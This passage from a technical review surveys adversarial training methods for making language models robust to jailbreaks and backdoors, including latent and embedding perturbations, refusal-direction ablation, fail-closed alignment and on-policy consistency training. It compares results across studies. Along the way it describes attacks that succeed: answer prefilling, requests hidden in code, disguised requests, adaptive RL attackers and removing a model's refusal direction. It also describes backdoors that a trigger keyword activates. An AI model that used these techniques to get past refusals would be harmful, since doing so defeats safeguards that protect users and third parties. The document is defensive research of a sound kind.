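The inner search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves $\delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the attack loss and shortens $\delta$ whenever its length exceeds the bound $\epsilon$. The researchers perturbed four layers (4, 12, 20 and 28), each with its own vector and bound. They did not perturb the response positions because the two steps favour different responses. To preserve normal behaviour, they added a third term, an ordinary DPO loss on helpfulness pairs, computed without perturbation.

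In the inflation question, suppose the inner step finds a disturbance with the same effect as the false hint, which changed the odds of D over C from 8:1 to 1:2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times \log(1/16) = -0.277$ and the defence loss is 0.841. Because the reference model is clean, the loss returns to 0.693, its starting value without a disturbance, only when the disturbed model again favours D by 8:1.

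Like the earlier losses on perturbed prompts alone, this one does not require invariance. For a small disturbance, the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are roughly $a + g \cdot \delta$, where $a$ is their clean value and $g$ is their gradient with respect to the activations. The worst disturbance of length $\epsilon$ points directly against $g$, so it lowers the log-odds to

$$a - \epsilon \lVert g \rVert$$

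Training can raise this quantity by making the model less sensitive, which shrinks $\lVert g \rVert$ and brings the model closer to invariance. Training can also raise the quantity by making the model more confident, which increases $a$ without narrowing the gap between the two states.

### The first results, from 2024

Researchers first tested the DPO version of latent adversarial training on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates. They took five models that another team had trained to answer harmfully after a secret keyword, and trained each one on harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, without using the keyword. A reward model then scored responses to prompts that contained the keyword, giving higher scores to safer responses.

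In four of the models, the average score rose from −8.6 before training to −4.7 after ordinary DPO and 2.0 after DPO with latent disturbances. In the fifth, ordinary DPO left the score at −12.7 and reportedly strengthened the backdoor, while DPO with latent disturbances removed it. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were less than one point lower with the disturbances than after ordinary DPO. This is good evidence for worst-case search, because nobody had to know the trigger or find prompts that resembled it, although the developer did need examples of the kind of behaviour to remove.

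The same paper's jailbreak experiments used supervised refusal training instead of DPO. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-chat and the harmful responses from another model, Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbed activations. The researchers could still jailbreak the model with a handwritten request disguised as a history question.

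Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, disturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Their preference method is continuous adversarial preference optimization, or CAPO. It replaces the DPO loss with one from a related method, identity preference optimization:

$$\left(\frac{\Delta_\delta(x)}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

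This loss has its minimum at a finite margin, unlike the DPO loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the minimum is where the perturbed model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the reference model's odds on clean input. Xhonneux and colleagues also gave the reference model clean input, and found that perturbing it made training unstable. They suggest that its probabilities on clean input are already roughly what is wanted.

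CAPO always used the same chosen response, "Sorry, I can't do that." The rejected response was a harmful continuation from an existing dataset, and the inner step made that continuation more likely. On 40 test requests to the small model Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak from 25%, 12.5% and 40% to zero. The trained model answered 90% of a set of harmless requests, down from 97.5% before training. Gemma gained no robustness when trained without the disturbances, so the preference pairs alone were not enough.

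The main attraction was speed. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAPO, against 1,568 seconds with an earlier method that searched for adversarial text during training. Xhonneux and colleagues also compared versions of Gemma trained with perturbations of different sizes. Across these models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under a search for adversarial text correlated at 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears.

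Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models also learned to respond to the phrasing of a request. The harmful training requests were mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". In conversation, the trained models tended to refuse requests in this style and accept the same requests when they began with "Could you please", whether or not the content was harmful. The continuous perturbations varied the embeddings around each training prompt, but evidently not enough to keep the models from associating commands with refusal.

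### Making the reference model robust

Both 2024 methods compare the perturbed model with an ordinary reference model. *Adversary-Aware DPO* added a stage that first makes the reference model robust. It used LLaVA models, which read images and text, with 200 harmful image-and-text prompts and 500 ordinary ones.

In the first stage, they searched for a bounded disturbance to the image that made the rejected response as likely as possible. They then trained the model to give the chosen response despite that disturbance, with an extra loss on ordinary tasks, and used the result as the reference model. In the second stage, they ran DPO with a new disturbance applied only to the model being trained, whose probabilities are the numerators in the DPO loss, as in latent adversarial training. The reference model received the clean image. They also tested each component alone and repeated the experiments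 with disturbances to the activations at four layers instead of the image.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5. The optimized-image attack searches for a separate misleading image for each request. Of the other two attacks, one uses harmful images with text, and the other pairs jailbreak text with relevant images. MM-Vet tests ordinary visual question answering.

| Training | Optimized image, success (%) | Harmful image and text, success (%) | Jailbreak text with image, success (%) | MM-Vet score |
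|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Robust reference only, image disturbed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Disturbed DPO loss only, image disturbed | 8.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Both, image disturbed | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Robust reference only, activations disturbed | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| Disturbed DPO loss only, activations disturbed | 31.5 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 28.9 |
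| Both, activations disturbed | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 25.1 |

Most of the improvement, and most of the decline on MM-Vet, came with the robust reference model. DPO training usually starts from the reference model, so a robust reference makes the trained model more robust from the start. The comparison doesn't include the robust reference model on its own, so it's unclear how much the DPO stage added. On LLaVA-1.5, the versions with a robust reference also used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and half as many passes through the data.

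Perturbing activations in the DPO loss with an ordinary reference model was the closest match to the 2024 backdoor method. It barely improved on ordinary DPO against optimized images and was clearly worse against harmful images with text. On LLaVA-1.6 it was worse than ordinary DPO on all four attacks compared, though some differences were small. *Adversary-Aware DPO* attributes the weakness to overfitting to particular activation patterns. These results suggest that the success on backdoors does not necessarily extend to jailbreaks, at least for this type of model and with so few training prompts.

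Disturbing the image worked better, but the optimized-image attack resembles the disturbance used in training. Jailbreak text is the more demanding test, and robustness to small pixel changes had little effect on it. The disturbed-image loss alone reached 9.1%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary DPO. On LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 21.3% and 27.1%.

### Training with the refusal mechanism disabled

An inner search isn't necessary if the developer already knows which internal change causes the failure. Earlier research found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in activation space. A developer can estimate it by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length one, then

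$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$$

removes its contribution from an activation vector $h$. Many jailbreaks weaken the same direction, so removing it imitates their effect without any jailbreak text.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the refusal direction from the model's activations during fine-tuning, in a method called DeepRefusal. They chose each layer with probability 0.5, and each token position within the chosen layers with the same probability, so on average a quarter of the locations lost the direction in each pass. The model still had to refuse, and in some examples it had to recover after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

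DeepRefusal uses a supervised loss that raises the probability of a desired response, either a refusal or an ordinary helpful answer. The harmful text serves only as an opening for the model to recover from. No term in the loss compares that text with the refusal, so DeepRefusal is not a preference-pair method.

On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal lowered the success rate of an attack that hides requests in programming code from 87.1% to 0.2%. Training on the same data without removing the refusal direction lowered it only to 46.7%, so the internal disturbance accounts for much of the gain. But on Mistral-7B, the same attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Robustness to one internal failure didn't guarantee robustness to another. When Xie and colleagues left the harmful openings out of the training data, removing the refusal direction still had no effect on Llama-3-8B, but attacks that supply the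 start of an answer succeeded 83.7% of the time, up from 0.4%.

The probability of removal during training had to be fairly high to protect the model. At 0.3, attacking the trained model by removing its refusal direction still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% at 0.5. Wrongful refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts rose from 20% with no removal to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

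Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that a model should have several independent ways of refusing, so that losing one does not make it comply. Each round of their method finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, adds it to those found before, and removes all of them at every layer and token position. Training then increases the probability of refusals with these directions removed. A second loss, computed with nothing removed, keeps the token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original model's. This method is also supervised and uses no preference pairs.

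After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B produced harmful answers on only 1% of test requests, compared with 97% in a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round. The last five directions were barely active on any of the prompts, so the model may by then have refused in a way that a linear direction doesn't capture.

Coalson and Hong generated the training completions with the base model, meaning the model before this training. It refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones helpfully, and a keyword filter discarded any answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. They worried that responses from another model would differ in tone and structure, and that training would teach this style instead of a new way to refuse. Supervised training is especially prone to this problem because it has no rejected response in the same style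 to cancel the style's effect.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B replaced the model's own responses with refusals from Llama-3-8B and the standard answers supplied with the harmless prompts. The model's own responses gave 46.8% lower attack success and 5.6% higher compliance with harmless requests. It isn't clear whether the 46.8% is a relative reduction or a reduction in percentage points. Attack success with the model's own responses averaged about 1.7%, so with the replacements it would be about 3% in the first case and near 48% in the second. The experiment replaced the refusals and the helpful answers together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

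Training a model on its own responses can also preserve its faults. Llama-2-7B already refused too many harmless prompts, so Coalson and Hong used Llama-3-8B's answers for the prompts that look harmful but aren't.

### From bounded disturbances to real prompts

The 2024 methods remain in use. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to statements about personality, using perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tests a modified form of embedding training on six models.

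Coalson and Hong provide the broadest comparison of the methods described here. It includes the supervised versions of latent and embedding training, but not the DPO version or CAPO. The first column below averages results for six kinds of jailbreak across five models, and the second averages results for two ways of finding and removing a refusal direction across four models. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from the XSTest benchmark that the five models answered.

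| Training | Jailbreak success (%) | Success after removing a refusal direction (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Embedding disturbances | 4.5 | 5.5 | 46.4 |
| Latent disturbances | 2.1 | 22.4 | 61.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.9 | 59.6 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 2.5 | 79.6 |

Latent adversarial training resisted jailbreaks well. It differed from fail-closed alignment by 0.44 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The results also show that training against activation disturbances can protect against real prompts that never appeared in training. Fail-closed alignment has a clearer advantage on harmless requests, although it still reduced compliance with them.

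The protection against other internal changes is less reliable. Removing a direction can move the activations further than the bound allowed in training, or in a way that the inner search never found. Xie and colleagues report that this attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 91.0% of the time after latent adversarial training, compared with 92.5% before it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method, in which the perturbation did not target a particular harmful response, on Llama-2-7B. Training had concentrated the refusal mechanism, with two components explaining about 74% of the variation in activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model.

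When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a model trained with perturbed embeddings. They conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to an attack tailored to it. With 520 test requests, the difference between the latent-trained and original models is within sampling error, but the latent-trained model clearly refused less often than the embedding-trained one.

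How latent adversarial training compares with other defences depends on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that adjusts activations while the model is in use. Latent training reached higher peak safety on three of four models, using about twice as much training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, safety was similar but latent training did more harm to general abilities. *MixAT* (2025) reports that embedding and latent training give limited protection against diverse text attacks, and adds such attacks to the perturbations used in training. This gives up part of latent training's main convenience, which is that developers don't have to supply adversarial prompts.

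The high rate of refusals on harmless requests may have a common cause. A perturbation should leave the right answer unchanged. People can check this by reading a rewritten question, but nobody can read an activation vector to check that it still represents the same request. The bound $\epsilon$ limits only the size of a disturbance, so even a small one could change the request's meaning. If a disturbance makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model, training against it teaches the model to refuse requests whose activations resemble those of harmless ones. No study here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the increase in wrongful refusals that Xie and colleagues found when they removed the refusal direction more often.

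The bound also gives little assurance that training covers the disturbances real prompts cause. The worst disturbance within it may be one that no prompt can produce, while a real hint may change the activations by more than $\epsilon$. To find the features that jailbreaks affect, Assogba and colleagues compared a request's activations with and without the surrounding jailbreak text, using only the tokens that both prompts shared. Developers could make the same comparison between the plain and hinted inflation questions to measure how far a false hint moves the activations at each layer, then set the bound accordingly.

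## Sampling from the model itself or from other models

Coalson and Hong trained on the model's own refusals because they feared that training on another model's refusals would also teach its tone. Many developers build preference pairs from the model's own responses for the same reason, and they often call such data on-policy. That label can be wrong when sampling involves a perturbation. A response is *on-policy* only if it comes from the model being trained, under the prompt and conditions used in training. A response to the hinted inflation question is on-policy for that question, but the model may be very unlikely to give it when asked the plain one.

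### What counts as on-policy under a perturbation

Suppose a model writes a 40-token response to the hinted question, and that its tokens have an average probability of 0.5 with the hint and 0.3 without it (both geometric means). The hint makes the whole response

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{40} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{8}$$

times as likely. On the plain question, the model's own response is therefore nearly a billion times rarer.

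Ratios this large are hard to interpret because they grow with length. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, use a measure that averages over tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum over $v$, which covers the whole vocabulary, equals the average probability of a token that the model samples at that point, so a model's own text scores about 1. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 1.01 on its own responses and 0.60 on responses from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. If the denominator is about 0.5 in both states, the 40-token response scores 1.0 with the hint and 0.6 without it. By this measure, the response differs from the model's clean-state output about as much as Qwen's responses differ from Llama's.

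Whether a pair is on-policy therefore depends on the prompt used in the loss. Same-state pairs scored on the perturbed prompt are on-policy when training begins. In a cross-state pair scored on the perturbed prompt, only the rejected response is on-policy. Neither response in a Meta-SecAlign pair is on-policy, because both were sampled from prompts without the injection.

DPO usually uses responses that the developer sampled once, before training, so the data also becomes less representative of the model's outputs as training continues. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) count samples from either the starting model or the current one as on-policy. This looser usage is common in the studies below.

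On-policy sampling has a specific advantage at the first update. Let $R$ be the set of responses with the right answer to the perturbed prompt $\tilde{x}$, and $W$ the set with a wrong one. If the chosen response is a random draw from the model's right responses, its average gradient is

$$\sum_{y \in R}\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})}{P_\theta(R \mid \tilde{x})}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(R \mid \tilde{x})$$

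and the same holds for rejected responses drawn from $W$. The factor in front of the DPO gradient starts at one half for every pair, so the average first step is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{P_\theta(R \mid \tilde{x})}{P_\theta(W \mid \tilde{x})}$$

This is the direction in which the log-odds of a right answer rise fastest. In the earlier hedging example, the same-state difference of −0.15 equals the hedging part of this gradient. Cross-state pairs gave −0.85, so they push against hedging more than five times as hard as the goal requires. The result applies only to the first step. A habit that does accompany wrong answers under this perturbation remains part of the gradient.

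### Pairs from one model or several

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the responses affects safety training. They first fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on general and safety data. They then built different sets of preference pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which people had compared responses from several Alpaca models. After DPO, they tested each model on 100 openly harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack.

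The table gives the results, with averages calculated from each model's figures. The last column gives a second measure, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success (%) | Six-model average (%) | Six-model average by refusal phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself, labelled by a reward model | 16 | 14.3 | 54.2 |
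| Pool of six similar-sized models, labelled by a reward model | 26 | 28.3 | 63.2 |
| Pool of all eleven models, labelled by a reward model | 30 | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Both from the dataset, labelled by people | 27 | 25.7 | 73.7 |
| Larger models chosen, the model itself rejected | 50 | 54.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o chosen, the model itself rejected | 56 | 53.8 | 77.3 |
| Dataset's chosen response, the model itself rejected | 64 | 56.5 | 85.7 |

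Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, according to GPT-4o's ratings. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with prompts from another safety dataset. When they repeated the comparison with ordinary prompts, the source made little difference to general ability, and each model's average accuracy on five benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points across sources.

The source of the responses explains only part of the gap between 16% and 56% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the GPT-4o pairs, GPT-4o's response was always chosen and the model's own response always rejected, without a check on either. The models had already had some safety training, so their own responses probably included good refusals, which DPO would have made less likely. The pools are a fairer comparison with the self-generated pairs because a reward model labelled both. The pools averaged 28.3% and 22.2%,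 against 14.3% for the self-generated pairs. With 100 test requests per model, some of the differences are within sampling error, but they are all in the same direction.

Training on the dataset's own pairs gave an average attack success rate of 25.7%. Replacing the rejected responses with the model's own, which made half of the data on-policy, raised the rate to 56.5%. The mismatch between the sources of the two responses, or the unchecked labels that came with it, did more harm than taking both responses from elsewhere. This comparison is the most useful one for perturbed pairs because unfiltered cross-state pairs have the same structure, with every chosen response from one distribution and every rejected response from another.

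By the refusal-phrase measure, however, pairs from the pool of eleven models beat self-generated pairs for five of the six models and tied for the other. The two measures disagree most for Mistral-7B-v0.3. After training on its own responses, it gave no stock refusal to 68% of the requests, but GPT-4o gave the highest harmfulness rating to only 3% of the model's responses. Mistral may have declined requests in its own words, or its answers may have been too poor to be harmful.

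### How easily a classifier can tell the responses apart

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixed sources to surface cues. The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within a few steps, while the loss on self-generated pairs fell slowly. They then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but in the self-generated pairs the scores of chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

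Across models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected responses moderately well. Attack success was high when the classifier separated them almost perfectly, which the researchers attribute to the model learning style instead of safety. It was also higher when the classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers suggest that in this case the responses differ too little in safety, or that the labels contradict each other.

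Developers could run this test on perturbed pairs before training. In the hedging example, a classifier that looks only for the hedging phrase would correctly label 92.5% of the individual responses in cross-state pairs and 57.5% in same-state pairs. High accuracy can signal a problem but doesn't prove one. Refusals and harmful answers, for example, are easy to tell apart by the difference the pairs are meant to teach. The test is more informative for questions like the inflation one, where the right letter varies between questions and a linear classifier has little to use except style.

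The researchers ran three controls but could not find the cue. The controls used the pairs with the dataset's response chosen and the model's own rejected. Without any control, these pairs gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%. Removing stray formatting from the model's responses, such as speaker labels and list symbols, gave 60%. Keeping only pairs whose two responses had the same relevance score from GPT-4 gave 53%. If each rate comes from 100 requests, the sampling error on a difference is about seven points, so none of these changes clearly matters. The length control equalized only the averages, so length could still predict which response was chosen in many pairs.

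The surface-cue explanation is therefore an inference from the loss curves and the classifier. Unchecked labels would produce a similar pattern, because a model can quickly learn to avoid its own style, including its own refusals. All the pairs came from ordinary SafeRLHF prompts with no hint, jailbreak or other disturbance added, so *More is Less* is evidence about mixing sources but only indirect evidence about mixing states. A similar problem could affect a pool like the one in OI-Bench, where the models that best resist distraction would supply more of the preferred responses.

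### Scoring the model's own samples with a frozen copy

Han and colleagues avoid preference labels altogether in *on-policy consistency training*. At each step, the current model samples a response $y$ to the perturbed prompt $\tilde{x}$. A frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_T$, reads the clean prompt $x$ and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The training signal for token $t$ is

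$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Training lowers the probability of tokens for which $\delta_t$ is large. Averaged over the model's own samples, the sum of these terms is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

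In the inflation example, the hinted model gives C 60% of the time and the clean copy gives it 10%. Training discourages a sampled C, which has a signal of $\log(0.60/0.10) = 1.79$, and encourages a sampled D, which has a signal of $\log(0.30/0.80) = -0.98$. The average signal over all four answers starts at 0.78 and reaches zero when the hinted model gives D 80% of the time. DPO on pairs that always prefer D has no such stopping point. The method works without anyone supplying the right answer, but it copies the clean copy's mistakes. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if some prompt already makes the frozen copy behave well.

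As with cross-state pairs, the loss does not stop the trained model's own clean behaviour from drifting.

The comparison method was supervised consistency training, in which the frozen copy answers the clean prompt in advance and the model learns to reproduce that answer when given the perturbed prompt. These targets come from the model itself but are off-policy for the perturbed prompt. Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of plain and hinted questions and tested them on 6,000 other pairs. The models gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after supervised training and 8.1% after on-policy training.

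Some of those errors would have happened without a hint. The hint itself raised the rate of the suggested answer by an average of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after supervised training and 2.4 after on-policy training. Agreement between answers to the plain and hinted questions rose from 83.0% before training to 86.1% after supervised training and 88.8% after on-policy training. These are good results for invariance to false hints, but neither training nor testing included true hints, so the results do not rule out that the model learned a rule about the option the hint names.

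For jailbreaks, the researchers trained on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a version disguised by role-play or a similar scenario. Both methods stopped nearly all of the fixed test attacks, which had succeeded 32% to 38% of the time before training. A stronger test used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had eight sessions of five attempts for each of 83 harmful requests, and the defence failed on a request if any of the 40 attempts succeeded. The table shows these results alongside scores on science questions (GPQA), mathematics (MATH-500) and following instructions (IFEval).

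| Model | Training | Adaptive attack success (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Supervised | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Supervised | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | On-policy | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
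| | Supervised | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | On-policy | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

On-policy training made the two Qwen models much more robust to jailbreaks than supervised training did. The two methods tied on gpt-oss-20b, but the tie means little. Supervised training left that model scoring 3.5% on a four-option test where guessing would score 25%, and a model that has stopped answering ordinary questions is also hard to jailbreak.

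On-policy training did less damage overall, but the phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title understates the losses from jailbreak training. Qwen3-8B lost more than 19 points on both GPQA and MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval. The phrase fits the hint experiments better. In those, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points on the three benchmarks with supervised training, and about seven at most with on-policy training.

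It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from sampling on-policy, because the two training methods also differed in other ways. In the hint experiments, supervised training used only the most likely response to each question, while on-policy training drew four fresh samples per prompt. In the jailbreak experiments on the Qwen models, supervised training used one response per prompt and on-policy training used eight. The learning rates and the number of passes through the data also differed. Fresh sampling is also slow. The three on-policy runs on hints took about 48 hours in total, compared with 2.5 hours for six supervised runs. For the Qwen jailbreak runs, the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so even these samples did not follow the model's ordinary distribution.

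Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, but a result from Pan and colleagues gives some idea of how cross-state pairs might do. They consider DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses newly sampled from the current model. For any model, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over its own samples is zero. As long as the factor in front of the DPO gradient stays near one half, the gradient terms from the rejected responses therefore average to roughly zero, leaving approximately supervised training on the chosen responses with a penalty for leaving the reference model. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, a large set of general prompts, this form of DPO won 37.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, and supervised training won 35.8%.

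Cross-state pairs with clean responses chosen and unfiltered perturbed responses rejected fit this description at the start of training, so they probably behave much like supervised consistency training, the weaker method in Han and colleagues' results. But if the developer filters the rejected responses to keep only wrong answers, they are no longer a random sample of the model's output, and their gradients do not cancel.

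### Evidence for off-policy and mixed data

Several studies of general preference training found that responses from other models work as well as the model's own, or better. None of these studies used perturbed prompts or measured safety. Most rely on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model. The resulting win rate is corrected for length.

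*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a model gains more from its own responses or from other models' depends on how far its training has progressed. The study compared each model's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, which come from many models, and labelled both sets with the same preference model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had extensive preference training, gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's. Zephyr, which had only had supervised training, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's responses as from its own. After one round of training on UltraFeedback's responses, however, Zephyr gained more from its own. A second round raised its win rate from 20.8% to 33.3% with its own responses, but only to 23.8% with more of UltraFeedback's.

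They explain this with two stages. At an early stage, a model needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and at a later stage it needs high-quality responses near its own best. To find the boundary, a preference model compares responses from the two sources on the same prompts, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. The model's own responses won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr at first and 66% for Zephyr after its first round, in line with the training results. The test failed for Zephyr after a first round on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but the other source still produced the larger gain.

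Li and Khashabi found that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better also depends on the type of task. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy DPO scored 5.7 points higher than off-policy DPO on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but about three points lower on creative writing and on personal recommendations. An equal mix of both kinds of data, with the same total number of pairs, gave the best overall results.

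*InCo-DPO* mixes the two sources within each response. A stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model being trained writes the rest. *InCo-DPO* samples five such responses per prompt and pairs the best with the worst. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised the average reward almost to that of the stronger model's own responses, while the on-policy measure $w$ fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

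Win rates in the table are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different prompts, labels and settings.

| Study | Model | Before (%) | Off-policy (%) | On-policy (%) | Mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | |
| Same | Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | |
| Same | Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | |
| Li and Khashabi | Tulu-3-8B | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
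| Same | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| InCo-DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Same | Gemma-2-9B | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |

Response quality explains much of this variation. Pan and colleagues sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels by reward score. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response was rejected. Making 10% of the data on-policy added 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good, but only 1.9 when they were poor.

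Li and Khashabi's results fit this explanation. They tried to make on-policy data more varied by raising the sampling temperature or asking the model for different answers, and performance got worse. The average reward of those responses was between −9.4 and −10.8, compared with −3.4 for the mixed data. The mixed data may therefore have worked better because its responses were better, whatever their source.

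These findings don't contradict *More is Less* as much as they first seem to. In Sun and colleagues' off-policy data, both responses in a pair came from the same collection of models and a preference model labelled them, so the source didn't determine the label. The harmful recipes in *More is Less* always took the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from the other.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) support this distinction with an experiment in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM-9B in seven European languages, using prompts without perturbations. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model scored them. Each preference pair used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. They repeated the experiment with responses from a smaller model, aya-3B, and also ran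 supervised training on each source's highest-scoring responses alone.

With all languages trained together, DPO raised EuroLLM's benchmark scores by an average of 0.4 points using its own responses and 0.2 points using aya-3B's. Supervised training left the average about unchanged using EuroLLM's own responses but lowered it by 6.8 points using aya-3B's. The source of the responses therefore made a large difference when the model imitated single responses, but very little when both responses in a pair came from the same outside model. This is consistent with the outside model's style largely canceling within a pair.

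Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't support their stronger conclusion that on-policy sampling, not data quality, explains the difference for DPO. The aya-3B model is weaker than EuroLLM as well as different from it (48.4 against 65.0 on the Danish tests), and the difference for DPO is small and reversed in two of the seven languages.

For perturbed pairs, the quality of the responses under the perturbation matters most. A capable model may still write mostly bad responses to a strong jailbreak, like Zephyr before its first round. Sun and colleagues' comparison could help here if the developer sampled from both sources on the perturbed prompts. For questions with a definite answer, such as the inflation question, Li and Khashabi's results on mathematics and coding favour the model's own responses, provided the model still answers some of these questions correctly.

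### Responses the model would never give by itself

The DPO loss does not prevent a model from learning a response that the reference model would never give. Some argue for self-generated data on the grounds that it does, because the loss measures everything relative to the reference. But when training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is one for every response, however unlikely. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight, and its gradient makes the chosen response more likely. The gradient with respect to a token's score is larger when the token is unlikely, since it is proportional to one minus the token's probability.

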